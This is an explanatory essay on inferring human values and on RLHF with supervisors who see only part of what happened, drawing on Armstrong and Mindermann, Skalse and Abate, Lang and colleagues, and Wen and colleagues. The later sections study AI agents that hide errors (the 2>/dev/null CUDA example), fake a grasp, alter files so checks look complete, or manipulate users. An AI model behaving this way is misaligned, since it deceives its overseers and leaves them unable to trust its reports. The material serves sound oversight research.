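| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

To check the last pair, note that the reversed greedy planner chooses the lowest reward. The lowest reward is −1, which belongs to eating.

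Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given any compatible pair, including the simplest, one short instruction produces π by running the pair's planner on its reward function. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair. For (p_g, R_π), the program only has to compare an action with the output of π and return 1 or 0. If the simplest compatible pair has a program of 1,000,000 bits and these conversions add at most 200, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so all three are close to the minimum.

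Reversing the signs adds just as little complexity. If (p, R) is an account of the man that everyone would accept, then (−p, −R) makes the same predictions and needs only two extra minus signs. A simplicity prior may still favour one of them. If each additional bit halves the probability, a 10-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1. But the proof doesn't establish which of the two is shorter, and even if the sensible pair were always shorter than its mirror image, it would also have to be shorter than the degenerate pairs.

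Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative support, that a sensible pair of planner and reward function is more complex than the degenerate pairs that fit the same behaviour. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one study they cite, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair would have to include that difference. It also needs information that isn't in the behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian observers explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers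 and economists have also looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes a very long program. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above never add more than some small number of bits c, and they leave the size of c to intuition. This is the weakest point of the formal argument, but it does little to support using simplicity to identify the sensible pair. A language in which "wanting" and "giving in" are short primitive terms would favour that pair only because its designer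 had already put a theory of human failings into it.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs does not rule out (p_π, 0), which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the same pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the two greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it should still allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

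### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the complexity theory in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a deliberately easy version of the problem, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to return only a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He argues that nobody knows how to solve even this version.

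Christiano's reason is that more data and computing power improve prediction, and a perfect prediction of the man includes the cake. To do better than the man, a system needs a model of his mistakes. Researchers often treat that model as a correction for noise, to be refined once the main method works, but Christiano considers it the main problem. He asks only for an approximation, so the objection that a useful assistant can manage without knowing anyone's values exactly does not answer him.

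Both arguments treat the person as a black box, so examining her internal reasoning might avoid the problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only one pair of hidden cards can beat. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has inferred from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of her reward function in the first.

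If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above one half, or that it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the estimate is below one half. This would distinguish the two cases only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The brain has no such labels, so we would have to assign them, which requires another interpretation of the same kind.

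### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly attribute values and failings to each other, and they often agree. Two friends of the dieter would probably both say that he gives in every evening. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such friends must share normative assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption might be that a choice people regret the next morning is more likely to have been a mistake. Another might be that nobody systematically pursues the opposite of what he values, which alone would exclude the pairs with reversed signs.

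If the man has a settled view of how he wants to eat, the assumption about regret can be wrong. But if he has no settled view, because he approves of eating the cake when he is at dinner and disapproves by breakfast, choosing the assumption partly decides what his values are.

Calibration replaces some of the guesswork with measurement. A psychologist could give the man tasks in which his reward is known, see how he errs, and assume he makes the same errors about the cake. Suppose he plays a game for points that he can exchange for money, and is indifferent between 10 points today and 15 tomorrow. A common model of impatience, hyperbolic discounting, divides a reward t days away by 1 + kt. Since 15 / (1 + k) = 10, his k is 0.5.

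Suppose the cake gives him pleasure c at once and causes him harm h two days later. He discounts the harm to h / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = h/2, so if he eats the cake tonight, c must be greater than h/2. Under a model that assumes he isn't impatient, the same choice would imply that c is greater than h, but under the calibrated model h could still be greater than c, so eating the cake may or may not be a mistake.

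A second choice can settle it. Suppose on Monday he turns down an offer of cake for Tuesday. A day ahead, he discounts the pleasure to c/1.5 and the harm to h/2.5, so he declines only if h is more than 1.67c. Together, the two choices imply that the harm is between 1.67 and 2 times the pleasure. Exponential discounting, which uses a fixed factor per day, could not explain this reversal.

The method assumes that the man wanted the points, that he is as impatient about food as about money, and that impatience is a failing. Someone who thought the man simply values cake more on the day he eats it could accept all the measurements and still reject the conclusion.

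Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman use Bayesian models to infer a person's biases and preferences together. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, these models identify biases such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. This method needs no separate calibration task, but the model must include the correct bias as a possibility. If a man eats cake because he misread the label, a model whose only possible bias is impatience will infer that he is very impatient.

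Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it from a list. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of the work, in which a planner with many adjustable parameters starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This starting point lets training settle on a planner near rationality, far from the one that always picks the worst option, so the method assumes that people are already fairly close to rational. The planner can instead be trained on examples whose rewards are known, but this brings back the assumptions of calibration. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward function in two separate steps and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

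In a chapter of *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) studies the kind of temptation a dieter faces. She uses an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu and later, under temptation, chooses an item from it. Someone who never faced temptation would have no reason to prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and cake. The dieter might prefer it because he knows he would order cake at the other restaurant. Milli shows that a system that ignores temptation and treats the person as rational cannot recover the preferences he had before he was tempted.

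Comparisons between menus can recover them. With n possible items, Milli's algorithm needs a number of menu comparisons that grows as n² log n, or as n log n for an approximate answer. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 1,700 or 86 comparisons for 20 items, which can form more than a million different menus. The guarantee requires the person to foresee his own temptation, because someone who expects to resist the cake has no reason to avoid the restaurant that serves it. Milli also takes the calm, earlier preferences as the target, a normative assumption that many dieters would share.

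Another chapter applies a single strong assumption to Twitter, where users like, click, share and reply, and nobody can say exactly how each action relates to what they value. Milli assumes that one rare, explicit signal, such as "don't show me this", is good evidence that the user does not value an item, and uses it to learn how to interpret the other actions. She implemented the model on data from millions of users. She had no record of what they valued to test it against, so she assessed qualitatively how well it captured the intended idea of value.

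A system that concludes someone is irrational also has a reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising the dieter's inferred reward would gain by taking the decision away from him. It might even gain from manipulating a fully rational person if it is slightly unsure what counts as his values afterwards. Suppose he can achieve a return of 10 if left alone. The AI could give him a craving that is easy to satisfy, for a return of 1,000 judged by the craving but only 5 judged by his original values. If it gives a 1% probability to the view that the craving would then be what he truly values, manipulation has an expected return of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which would explain what is wrong with this manipulation.

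### A supervisor model that is slightly wrong

The designers of most reward-learning systems pick a planner rather than having the system infer one. They usually know that the planner is only roughly right, and they hope that the learned values will be roughly right too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out when this hope is justified.

Let f be the supervisor model the system assumes and g the rule the supervisor actually follows. If her true reward function is R*, the system observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate also require that the system would recover a reward function equivalent to R* if the supervisor did follow f, and that f can produce every policy that g can. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward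 functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed supervisor | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
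| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann-rational model does fairly well in the middle column. Suppose an analyst can open one of three sources, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, and out of habit she opens them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. No value of β would produce these percentages. A system that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will still infer that the first source is best, because she opens it most often. It will also wrongly rank the worthless source above the one worth 2, which does no harm while the best source is available but would lead the system to choose the worthless one if the best source went offline.

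The dieter does not meet this condition. If eating cake is a mistake, his most frequent action is not his best one, and the guarantee fails even for the optimal policy. The Boltzmann-rational model can therefore handle many patterns of error, but not a bias that causes the wrong choice most of the time.

Since equivalence either holds or doesn't, these results don't show whether a small error in f leads to a small or a large error in the values. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions after removing harmless differences, which are potential shaping, redistribution over successor states and overall scale. Half of this distance ranges from 0, if the functions rank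 all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders, and is about 0.5 if the functions are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees a low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policies has a high regret.

With this measure they can state exactly which errors the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates. It keeps the inferred reward function within a distance ε of the truth if and only if

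g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is some change that moves every reward function by at most ε. In other words, the real supervisor must behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational supervisor with slightly different values would. A small bonus for long reports could meet this condition. The dieter's bias does not, because a Boltzmann-rational person who ate cake every evening would have very different values from his.

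Value learning can tolerate few plausible errors in its assumptions about how the supervisor behaves. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward can guarantee a small error in the inferred values when the observed policy differs slightly from what the model predicts. This includes the Boltzmann-rational model. With β = 1, a supervisor who values A over B by 0.02 picks A 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

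They agree that the example is not too concerning on its own, since a nearly indifferent supervisor loses little either way. But requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't remove the problem. A function can be large because of a bonus of 100 for a first draft that is cancelled at the next step, while the preference that affects any decision is still only 0.02.

A wrong discount factor also causes trouble when an agent plans with the fitted reward function and the correct factor. Suppose the analyst can finish a task directly or make a detour through an extra step, and that going directly is better by 1. Her true discount factor is 0.95 per step, but the system assumes 0.94. One reward function that fits her behaviour differs from her real values by subtracting 940 for starting the detour and adding 1,000 for completing it. With the assumed factor the two changes cancel, since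 −940 + 0.94 × 1,000 = 0, so this function fits as well as her real values do. With the true factor they add 10 to the value of the detour, since −940 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 10. The agent would therefore make the detour, which now looks better by 9.

Skalse and Abate show that any mismatch, however small, can have this effect in any environment where actions affect outcomes. No upper bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the true and inferred reward functions. This is a problem because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

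The same holds if the system is wrong about the outcomes of actions. If it doesn't know that the archive now returns mostly preprints, it can fit the analyst's requests with the rewards (8.5, −6.5) from the earlier example, which make a request look harmful at the true odds. A mistake about a single action in a single state is enough for the theorem to apply.

### How much the worst case matters

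These theorems are about guarantees, which a single bad reward function can break. In the detour example, the error came from offsetting rewards of about 1,000 in a task where the real stakes were 1. If they had been about 10, the error would have been 0.1, too little to change the decision. A learning method that favours small or sparse rewards might never choose the bad function. Skalse and Abate accept this, and show that if the true reward function probably lies in some restricted set, and the system also picks from that set, robustness within the set is enough for a guarantee that holds with the same probability. But someone has to choose a set that excludes the bad functions and includes the true one. For example, if only a single step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal, but few tasks people care about have only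 one rewarded step.

Chan and colleagues (2021) ran reward-learning experiments with many biases from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate summarise the results as showing that a wrong supervisor model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. The first result agrees with the theory. The second is more encouraging than the theorems, which allow a large error at any level of accuracy. The findings are compatible because the theorems cover the worst case, which a particular learning method may not reach in an experiment.

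A model can also be wrong about the options the person had. An analyst who cites a weak source because the better one is behind a paywall will seem to prefer the weak source if the model treats both as available to her. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors, and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that the effect is catastrophic in some cases.

People who know that a machine is learning from them may try to teach it, exaggerating a movement to make its purpose clear instead of doing the task in the best way. Milli proves that, when person and robot share the same goal, assuming that the person is simply pursuing the reward is more robust than assuming that they are teaching. Her experiments with human data support this and show that the teaching assumption is sensitive to error. A designer who isn't sure how people behave may therefore do better with the simpler model, which assumes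 that they are pursuing the reward, even if some of them are trying to teach.

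## Supervisors who cannot see the outcome

A supervisor with clear values and good judgment can still reward the wrong behaviour if she doesn't know what the agent did. Suppose a scientist asks an AI agent to set up her workstation. The agent has to install the drivers for her graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs use the card for calculations. She judges its work from a log of its commands' output. But the agent can discard a command's error messages by adding 2>/dev/null to the end of the command. If it does this when installing CUDA and the installation fails, the log will contain a success message for the drivers and nothing about CUDA. She would see the same log if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

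Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to work out what RLHF learns from a supervisor who sees only part of what happened.

### How RLHF comes to reward appearances

In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment and the supervisor sees only an observation o, such as the log. She forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory s that might lie behind the observation. She then values the observation at its expected return:

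(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

B is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and G is the list of true returns. When the supervisor compares two observations, she follows the usual comparison model, but with the return she expects given each observation in place of the true return.

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw the trajectories themselves. It therefore gives each trajectory the value of the observation it produced. If O(s) is the observation that trajectory s produces, the fitted return function is, up to a constant,

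G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

Training then selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, the one whose results look best to her. Lang and colleagues note that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

The table gives the returns in the CUDA example, with a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure.

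| What happens after the agent installs the drivers | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | Success messages for drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| The agent stops | Success message for drivers | 1 |
| CUDA fails and the error message appears | Success message for drivers, error for CUDA | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent has hidden the message | Success message for drivers | −5 |

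Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When the scientist sees the short log, which covers only the drivers, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, so she values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the agent leaves error messages on, its true expected return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and she estimates it correctly. If the agent hides them, its true expected return falls to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but she estimates it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors.

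She is already quite suspicious in this example. Hiding a failure is worthwhile unless she rates the short log below an honest error message, which she values at −4. She does so only if she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. If the penalty for hiding were 5 instead of 1, a hidden failure would be bad enough to lower the threshold to 50%.

Suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. Stopping always produces the short log. Trying CUDA with hidden errors produces the same log when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her than stopping, however she interprets the short log, so standard RLHF can never teach the agent to stop. If she is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure, stopping looks like a cover-up,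 so the agent learns to try the installation openly. Its expected return is then −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which she could not correct for this by voting differently. With invented figures, suppose that action b always produces an outcome worth 1. Action c has a 90% chance of producing an outcome worth 10, which looks the same to her as b's, and a 10% chance of producing the same outcome as action a, which is worth 0 and looks different. The best action is c, with an expected return of 9, but the agent does not learn to choose it. Her votes can't distinguish b's outcome from the one worth 10, so RLHF gives both the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a's outcome, the agent chooses b, which gets the higher score every time. If it is lower, the agent chooses a.

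### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. They define both by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, and J_obs(π) the expected return as it looks to the supervisor. The average overestimation E⁺(π) counts only trajectories that look better than they are, and the average underestimation E⁻(π) only those that look worse:

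E⁺(π) = average of max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(π) = average of max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, meaning that the supervisor overestimates its work by more and it looks better to her. The agent that hides its errors does this. Its E⁺ is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, while the honest agent's is 0. The definition doesn't require intent. Lang and colleagues base it on Park and colleagues' account of deception, which requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth.

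A policy shows overjustification if both its E⁻ and its J are lower than the reference policy's. Such a policy reduces how much the supervisor underestimates its work, but performs worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their software example of overjustification involves installing Python, a programming language, and NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. A "verbose" option prints a long report, which the supervisor would rather not read. Installing Python alone is worth 1. Adding NumPy brings the total to 6 with the default option or 5 with the verbose option, while a visible failure brings it to 0. If the NumPy installation succeeds half the time, the default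 option is best, with an expected return of 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose option.

Now suppose that when the supervisor sees only a success message for Python, she thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed too. She values that log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The default option then looks worth 0.75 to her and the verbose one 2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to print reports she doesn't want. If she were instead 90% sure that NumPy was installed, she would value the log at 5.5, and the agent would learn to skip NumPy and rely on her assuming it was there.

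According to the main theorem, RLHF can go wrong only through these two failures under the model's assumptions. Suppose each state always produces the same observation and RLHF has found a policy that maximises J_obs. If that policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one.

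The proof is short. For any trajectory, the overestimation minus the underestimation is G_obs(s) − G(s), so for any policy

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The learned policy looks better than the optimal policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual performance is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned policy must produce either more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

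The theorem doesn't establish how much value RLHF loses, or that it always loses any. In some of Lang and colleagues' examples, the learned policy looks better than it is but is still the best one available. The terms "deceptive" and "overjustifying" also cover more than they suggest. The agent that skips NumPy counts as both. It counts as overjustifying, even though it has justified nothing, because the supervisor slightly underestimates the best policy but doesn't underestimate this agent.

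### Misled evaluators in experiments

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several cases of evaluators with false beliefs about what an AI system did. In a case from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, and people rewarded it. In a 2024 experiment with a simulated evaluator, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist looked complete.

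Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators with limited time or expertise on question answering and programming. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rose, but so did their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted. Lang and Forré summarise the result as showing that the trained models led evaluators to believe performance was better than it was.

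To test whether reinforcement learning would have this effect whatever it rewarded, Wen and colleagues ran RLHF again with a reward based on ground truth. The model earned reward only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed all their unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does. Correctness went up. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original reward. This suggests that the original reward was the main source of the problem.

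The comparison also roughly fits the definition of deceptive inflation if the model trained on correctness is the reference policy. The model trained on the imperfect reward had higher approval than the reference and led people to accept more wrong answers.

The more correct models did not always seem more convincing. In question answering, the reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not reward better explanations. Evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A developer who used approval as the label would have penalised correct answers for poor explanations. In programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

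These evaluators could read the whole answer, unlike the scientist with her log, but they lacked the time or knowledge to check it. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for deceptive inflation. In both cases, the reward model gives the same score to two outputs that the evaluator can't tell apart.

### Telling the learning system what the supervisor believes

Standard RLHF makes these mistakes partly because it treats the supervisor's vote as a judgment of what happened rather than of what she thinks happened. If the designers know B, they can correct this by looking for a reward function whose returns, averaged over her beliefs, predict her votes.

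Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated supervisor in four settings. They trained each reward function on the exact probabilities of her choices between all 28 pairs of trajectories, then computed the best policy for it. For each setting and method, all ten training runs led to the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | How she reads the short log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models her belief | Best policy |
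|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Skip NumPy | Install, default log | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install, verbose log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, and modelling the belief recovered the best policy in three. The NumPy settings show how this works. Some runs have unambiguous logs, such as those in which NumPy visibly fails, and comparing them is enough to determine that installing Python and stopping is worth 1. The system can also infer from her votes that the short log looks worth 5.5 to her, and it is given her belief that this log means a 90% chance of silent success. If x is the return of a silent success,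 which she can never see directly, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5, so x = 6.

This doesn't work in the first CUDA setting because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. Her votes determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, returns of 1 for an open success and 21 for one with hidden errors fit her votes as well as the true returns, which are 11 for both. An agent maximizing those incorrect returns would hide its errors. The reward function still penalizes hidden failures, but the imaginary bonus for success outweighs the penalty.

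In the other CUDA setting, which has the same gap in the evidence, training found a reward function that led to the best policy, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck. The correction is therefore reliable in only two of the four settings, the ones with NumPy. Even there, it depends on an exact model of a simulated supervisor, so the experiment shows that the idea can work in principle but gives little evidence of how well it would work with people.

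### The ambiguity that remains

The remaining gap has an exact description. Her votes determine every difference between the expected returns of two observations, and so they determine B·G up to a constant. Another return function G̃ fits the votes if B·G̃ differs from B·G only by a constant c. Since the probabilities in each row of B add up to one, this means that G̃ = G + G′ + c, where

B·G′ = 0.

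The functions G′ that satisfy this equation form the kernel of B, written ker B. Adding any of them to the returns leaves her expectations unchanged.

G̃ must also be a return function that some reward function could produce. Let Γ be the operation that turns a reward function into a return function by adding up the discounted rewards along each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that it can produce. Lang and colleagues therefore prove that the votes leave open exactly the changes in

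ker B ∩ im Γ,

plus the constant. They call this set the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, adding a function from this set to G can change which policy is best.

Suppose that the scientist sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded and a 20% chance that the agent concealed a failure. Here are two possible sets of values:

| | Success | Concealed failure | Expected value of the clean log |
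|---|---|---|---|
| First return function | 10 | −10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Second return function | 5 | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |

She would rate the clean log at 6 under either function, so she would cast the same votes about it. But success is better than a concealed failure by 20 under the first function and worse by 5 under the second. If the first function is true and an agent optimises the second, it will prefer to fail and conceal it, for a regret of 20. The difference between the two functions, (−5, 20), is in ker B because 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0. Any multiple of it is also in ker B, so her votes about this log do not limit how high a reward the learned reward function could assign to a concealed failure.

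Whether the difference also belongs to im Γ depends on the rest of the task. If the steps that lead to a concealed failure also occur in runs that she can read correctly, comparisons of those runs may determine the steps' rewards, as they did for Python. But if a concealed failure ends in a state that she only sees as a clean log, nothing else determines that state's reward.

It can also help to have a second log that leads her to consider success and concealed failure equally likely. The first return function assigns this log a value of 0 and the second assigns it 7.5, so her votes about it will show which function is right. She still can't tell what happened in any single run, but her votes are informative as long as her uncertainty varies from log to log and the system knows by how much.

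In practice the designers will know her beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a sufficiently small error in B leads to a correspondingly small error in the inferred returns, but the size of that error depends on the task. In the NumPy example, if the system assumes the trusting supervisor is 80% sure of a silent success when she is really 90% sure, it solves 0.2 × 1 + 0.8x = 5.5 and gets about 6.6 instead of 6. If it assumes the suspicious supervisor is 5% sure when she is really 10% sure, it solves 0.95 × 1 + 0.05x = 1.5 and gets 11 instead of 6. A small mistake about her beliefs matters more when she gives an outcome a low probability, because her votes then reveal less about its value.

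Modelling the supervisor's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement if some ambiguity remains. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, some of the return functions that fit the votes lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for learning methods that favour the safe functions among those that fit, or that act cautiously when the functions conflict.

### Beliefs about features

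A person reading a log thinks something like "CUDA probably isn't installed, and the agent may be covering that up", rather than assigning a probability to every sequence of states the computer might have gone through. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties that the person cares about.

Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is really present in trajectory s, and let R(ω) be the value that she places on feature ω. The return adds up the values, weighted by the strength of each feature:

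G(s) = Σ λ_ω(s) × R(ω)

Her feedback on an observation uses the same values R(ω) but replaces the true strengths with the ones that she believes in, ε(o):

feedback(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) × R(ω)

A learning system that knows ε can treat her praise or criticism as a response to what she thought she saw, use it to find R, and then apply R to λ.

In one example, a child named Alice rates stories. Children care about four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice rates a story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons 1, and a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons 4. The only values that fit both ratings are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Her ratings of two more stories show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at 1. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion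 of any story, as long as the list of features is right and her opinion depends on them linearly.

In that example, Alice's beliefs about the stories are true. In another, a human evaluator rates blocks of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. Suppose she values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −8. She rates the faulty block at 3 because she notices only that it is valid. A system given the block's real features but not her beliefs would infer that validity and a vulnerability together are worth 3. If the system were also told that she missed the vulnerability, it would infer only that validity is worth 3. It would still have no information about how she values vulnerabilities, because she hasn't recognised one in any of the blocks, so it could even learn to reward them.

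If the designers add a valid block with a vulnerability she notices, she rates it at −5. The system can then infer that a vulnerability is worth −8, and that the block she rated at 3 is really worth −5. She needs to catch only some of the vulnerabilities, but the system has to know which ones she caught.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features the supervisor believes are present in the observations. The first set of code blocks fails this test because she believes none of them has a vulnerability, and no weighted sum of zeros can represent a block that has one. Knowing something about the supervisor's values in advance can make up for missing observations. For example, if the designers know that children who like scary stories dislike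 moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough for Alice.

### Belief models that only need to cover the true one

Designers are unlikely to know the exact list of features in a person's head, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can produce. A model that covers the supervisor's true one may use different or more detailed features. If a covering model is also complete, the system can use it to infer her return function without knowing the true model. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

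In their example, a hand can press a button in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't see how high up the hand and the button are. She cares whether the hand is over the button when it presses, regardless of the scene's orientation. The designers' model is more detailed than her own thinking because it treats every layout as a separate feature, but it requires layouts that are rotations or mirror images of each other to have equal rewards. It covers her true model and is complete. Without that requirement, a reward function could add a bonus for pressing the button in one layout and subtract the same amount in its mirror image. The two layouts look the same from below, so the changes would cancel in her expectations.

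For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from foundation models, large AI systems trained on broad data. Nobody has tested the proposal in their paper. A capable foundation model receives the full trajectory, and its internal activations serve as the true features λ. A second model receives only what the supervisor saw, and its activations serve as her beliefs ε. The designers fit weights that predict her feedback from the second model's activations, then apply the same weights to the first model's activations to score what the agent actually did.

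This assumes that the first model can detect the features she cares about, including those she can't detect herself, and that some linear translation turns its activations into her concepts. Lang and Forré draw encouragement from sparse autoencoders, which find linear translations from a model's activations to features that people can interpret. The same translation must also turn the second model's activations into her beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part.

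They offer three ways of building the second model. If information is simply missing from what the scientist sees, the second model could be the first model, reading only what she sees. The procedure is nearly the same as ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model reads the scientist's log during fitting and sees the full trajectory only afterwards. This works only if the model's guesses about the missing information resemble hers. If the model interprets a short log as an obvious cover-up and she interprets it as an early stop, the model will attribute her approval to the cover-up.

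When the supervisor sees everything but doesn't understand it, the designers could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in training, hoping it has similar blind spots. The aim is for the model's activations to contain the supervisor's mistake, but an instruction might change what the model writes without changing its activations. Some studies have found that a model's activations can be used to tell whether a statement is true even when its output is false, which would be a problem here. More encouragingly, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed activations that also helped to predict their brain activity.

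The proof also assumes that the supervisor gives each observation a score, but comparisons between pairs reveal scores only up to a constant. This is harmless if the total strength of all features is the same in every case. The activations of foundation models generally don't have that property, so the guarantee fails. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

### What the system must know about the supervisor

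These methods don't require a supervisor who sees everything, but they need a detailed model of how she thinks. The designers have to know what she saw when she gave each piece of feedback, what she concluded from what she saw (expressed as either probabilities over trajectories or the strength of each feature), and how she turned those conclusions into feedback. Lang and colleagues assume she follows a Boltzmann-rational rule. They admit this is unrealistic and add that real supervisors are likely to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

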